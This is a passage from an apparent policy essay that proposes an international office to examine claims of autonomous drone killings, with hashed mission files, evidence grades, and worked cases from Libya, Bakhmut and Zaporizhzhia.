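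A dishonest army might include an innocent file alongside the real one and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, each drone's serial number could determine where its file goes in the batch, so there is room for only one file per drone. Even then, the army could swap a file before the end of the day, a crew could load different instructions by hand, and nobody could force the army to open a file.

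### Who may see the records

The basic problem is that the transparency needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that an enemy can exploit, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman say in a passage quoted by Lamberth and Scharre (2023). Trusted third parties can reduce this risk. Examiners whom both sides accept could read the files on the army's own premises and take away only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the crew entered coordinates, whether anyone had marked the particular object that was attacked, and how many objects in the search area the software could have attacked. The answers to the first two would hardly help an enemy, and they would often establish the mode of engagement.

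The army could keep more sensitive details secret until it had replaced the software, up to a fixed limit of perhaps ten years. Delayed release would not help a family or a negotiator who needs an answer now. Independent examiners may also be hard to find, because most engineers who understand targeting software have worked for an army or its suppliers.

Some governments may prefer to begin by sharing their procedures. Britain told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that countries could build international confidence by voluntarily sharing how they conduct legal reviews, according to the United Nations transcript. This would be a start, but it would not show whether an army had followed its procedures in a particular attack.

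### Grades of finding and what to publish

A claim of autonomous killing has four parts, so a single verdict of true or false is not enough. The examiners could grade each part, assuming the earlier parts are true.

| Grade | When examiners would use it |
|---|---|
| Established | Independent kinds of evidence agree, the examiners have handled some of it themselves, and no reasonable alternative remains |
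| Probable | The point is more likely true than false, but a reasonable alternative remains |
| Unresolved | There is some direct evidence, such as a participant's account, but too little to decide |
| Unsupported | People have asserted or inferred the point, but nobody has produced direct evidence |
| Contradicted | The evidence makes the point unlikely |

They should also grade the claim as a whole, because each part can be "probable" even when the whole claim is not. Each part would need a probability of about 84% for the whole claim to be more likely than not.

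A fair rule would count a refusal to cooperate against an army only if it had deposited a hash for the drone in question. The examiners would then know that a mission file had existed, and could reasonably draw a conclusion if the army refused to produce it. In other cases, they should publish the refusal without changing the grade. Counting every refusal against the army would give armies a reason to open their files, but it would also treat secrecy as proof of guilt.

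Unlike the two navies, the examination office should publish its results, including the grades, the kinds of evidence behind them and the names of governments that refused to answer. It can withhold code, target images and witnesses' names. If it publishes the grades in machine-readable form, the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database could show them beside their own entries. Appearing on an official list could make a false claim look serious, so each entry should carry its grade in the title.

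### Three claims under this design

Suppose that the office had existed since 2020, that Ukraine had joined, and that Russia and Turkey had not.

The office would have opened the Libya file in spring 2021, because paragraph 63 names a weapon, an area and a period of about ten weeks, and the office could have questioned the panel that wrote it. It would first have asked the panel whether its source had watched a crew program the drones, and whether those drones were Kargu-2s. The panel could have described the source's position without giving a name. The office would have asked STM whether the version it delivered could attack an object that no operator had marked, and asked Turkey for a recording from a control station. It would have asked Haftar's army for the names of the dead and the dates they died.

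Perhaps only the panel would have answered. Even so, before most of the press noticed the story, the office could have announced that the panel had not attributed any death to a Kargu-2. The grade for the whole claim would probably have been "unsupported". An eyewitness account from a drone crew could have raised the grade for the choice of target, but not the grade for the deaths.

In the Bakhmut case, the office would have written to Kokhanovskyy in June 2026, as soon as the story appeared, to ask about the date, the coordinates, the original video from the piloted drones and what the launch crew had already seen of the area. It would also have asked Ukraine's defence ministry which unit approved the launch, and Russia whether it had lost soldiers and a truck there that day.

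Ukraine would not have had to report the test, because nobody has alleged that civilians died or that the drones hit something by mistake. But as a member, it would have had to answer questions about a public claim. It might have refused, particularly if the test had broken Ukraine's own rules. In that case the office would have had only Kokhanovskyy's account and perhaps some commercial satellite images, and would have graded the claim "unresolved". Film from before and after the attack, together with the mission file, could have raised the grade to "probable" or even "established".

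In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine could have sent its initial report by 21 July, about a month before The New York Times published its investigation. The report would have marked the date and the three deaths as known, the number of drones as estimated, and how they chose their target as unknown. Examiners could have watched Ukrainian specialists copy the drones' storage modules, and could have deposited a hash of the data that day. They would have asked which drone each module came from and how much of the flight the radio recordings covered. An outside laboratory could have tested the recovered program.

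The office would have asked Russia for the mission file and the limits of the search area, and Russia would probably have ignored the request. The examiners could still have concluded that software was probably choosing a propane tank when the drone crashed. They would have had to add that the three people who died were not its target. They would not have been able to establish whether the crew had confined the drone to that one station.

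| Part of the claim | Libya | Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack took place | Probable for Kargu-2 attacks in general | Unresolved | Established |
| People died | Unsupported for any particular Kargu-2 attack | Unresolved | Established |
| This weapon killed them | Unsupported | Unresolved | Established, if the fragments match |
| Software chose the target | Unsupported, unless the panel's source had first-hand knowledge | Probable, if the attack happened as described | Probable |
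| Whole claim | Unsupported | Unresolved | Probable, but the dead were not the target |

These are the likely grades without help from the state that launched the weapons, which for Bakhmut is Ukraine. The office would have depended on Ukraine's cooperation in that case and examined an accusation by Ukraine in another, and it would have had to be equally rigorous in both.

### What needs the attacking state's consent

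| Step | Without the attacking state | What its cooperation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file and publish its status | Possible | An initial report from the army that knows most |
| Confirm the attack, the deaths and the weapon | Often possible if someone else controls the site | Access to ground that the attacker holds |
| Find out whether an operator had a live link | Sometimes possible from radio recordings or an intact drone | Recordings from the control station |
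| Find out what the crew told the weapon to attack | Possible only with readable storage or a member of the crew | The mission file |
| Find out what the software detected | Rarely possible | The operational log, if it survived, or a test with the original software |
| Correct the fault | Not possible | New settings, a software update or a ban on using the weapon in some places |

The first two steps are worth taking even if no major military power joins. They would have separated the strong parts of each claim from the weak ones while journalists were still writing about it. They require no secret information, and a few governments or a university could pay for them.

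Inspectors without access can do much less to establish how a target was chosen. They can compare many attacks, interview deserters and examine any computer that survives, but an army that encrypts its drones can block most of this. Once encryption is routine, "unresolved" may be the best grade outsiders can justify on this point in most cases. An attacker may occasionally volunteer the evidence, as Kokhanovskyy did in part.

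Sealed mission files would help most in disputes between states that expect to keep dealing with each other, such as allies after a friendly-fire accident or rivals after a clash in peacetime. The army has to deposit the hashes before anyone complains, so a government that joins the system after a disputed attack could not use this method to clear its crew.
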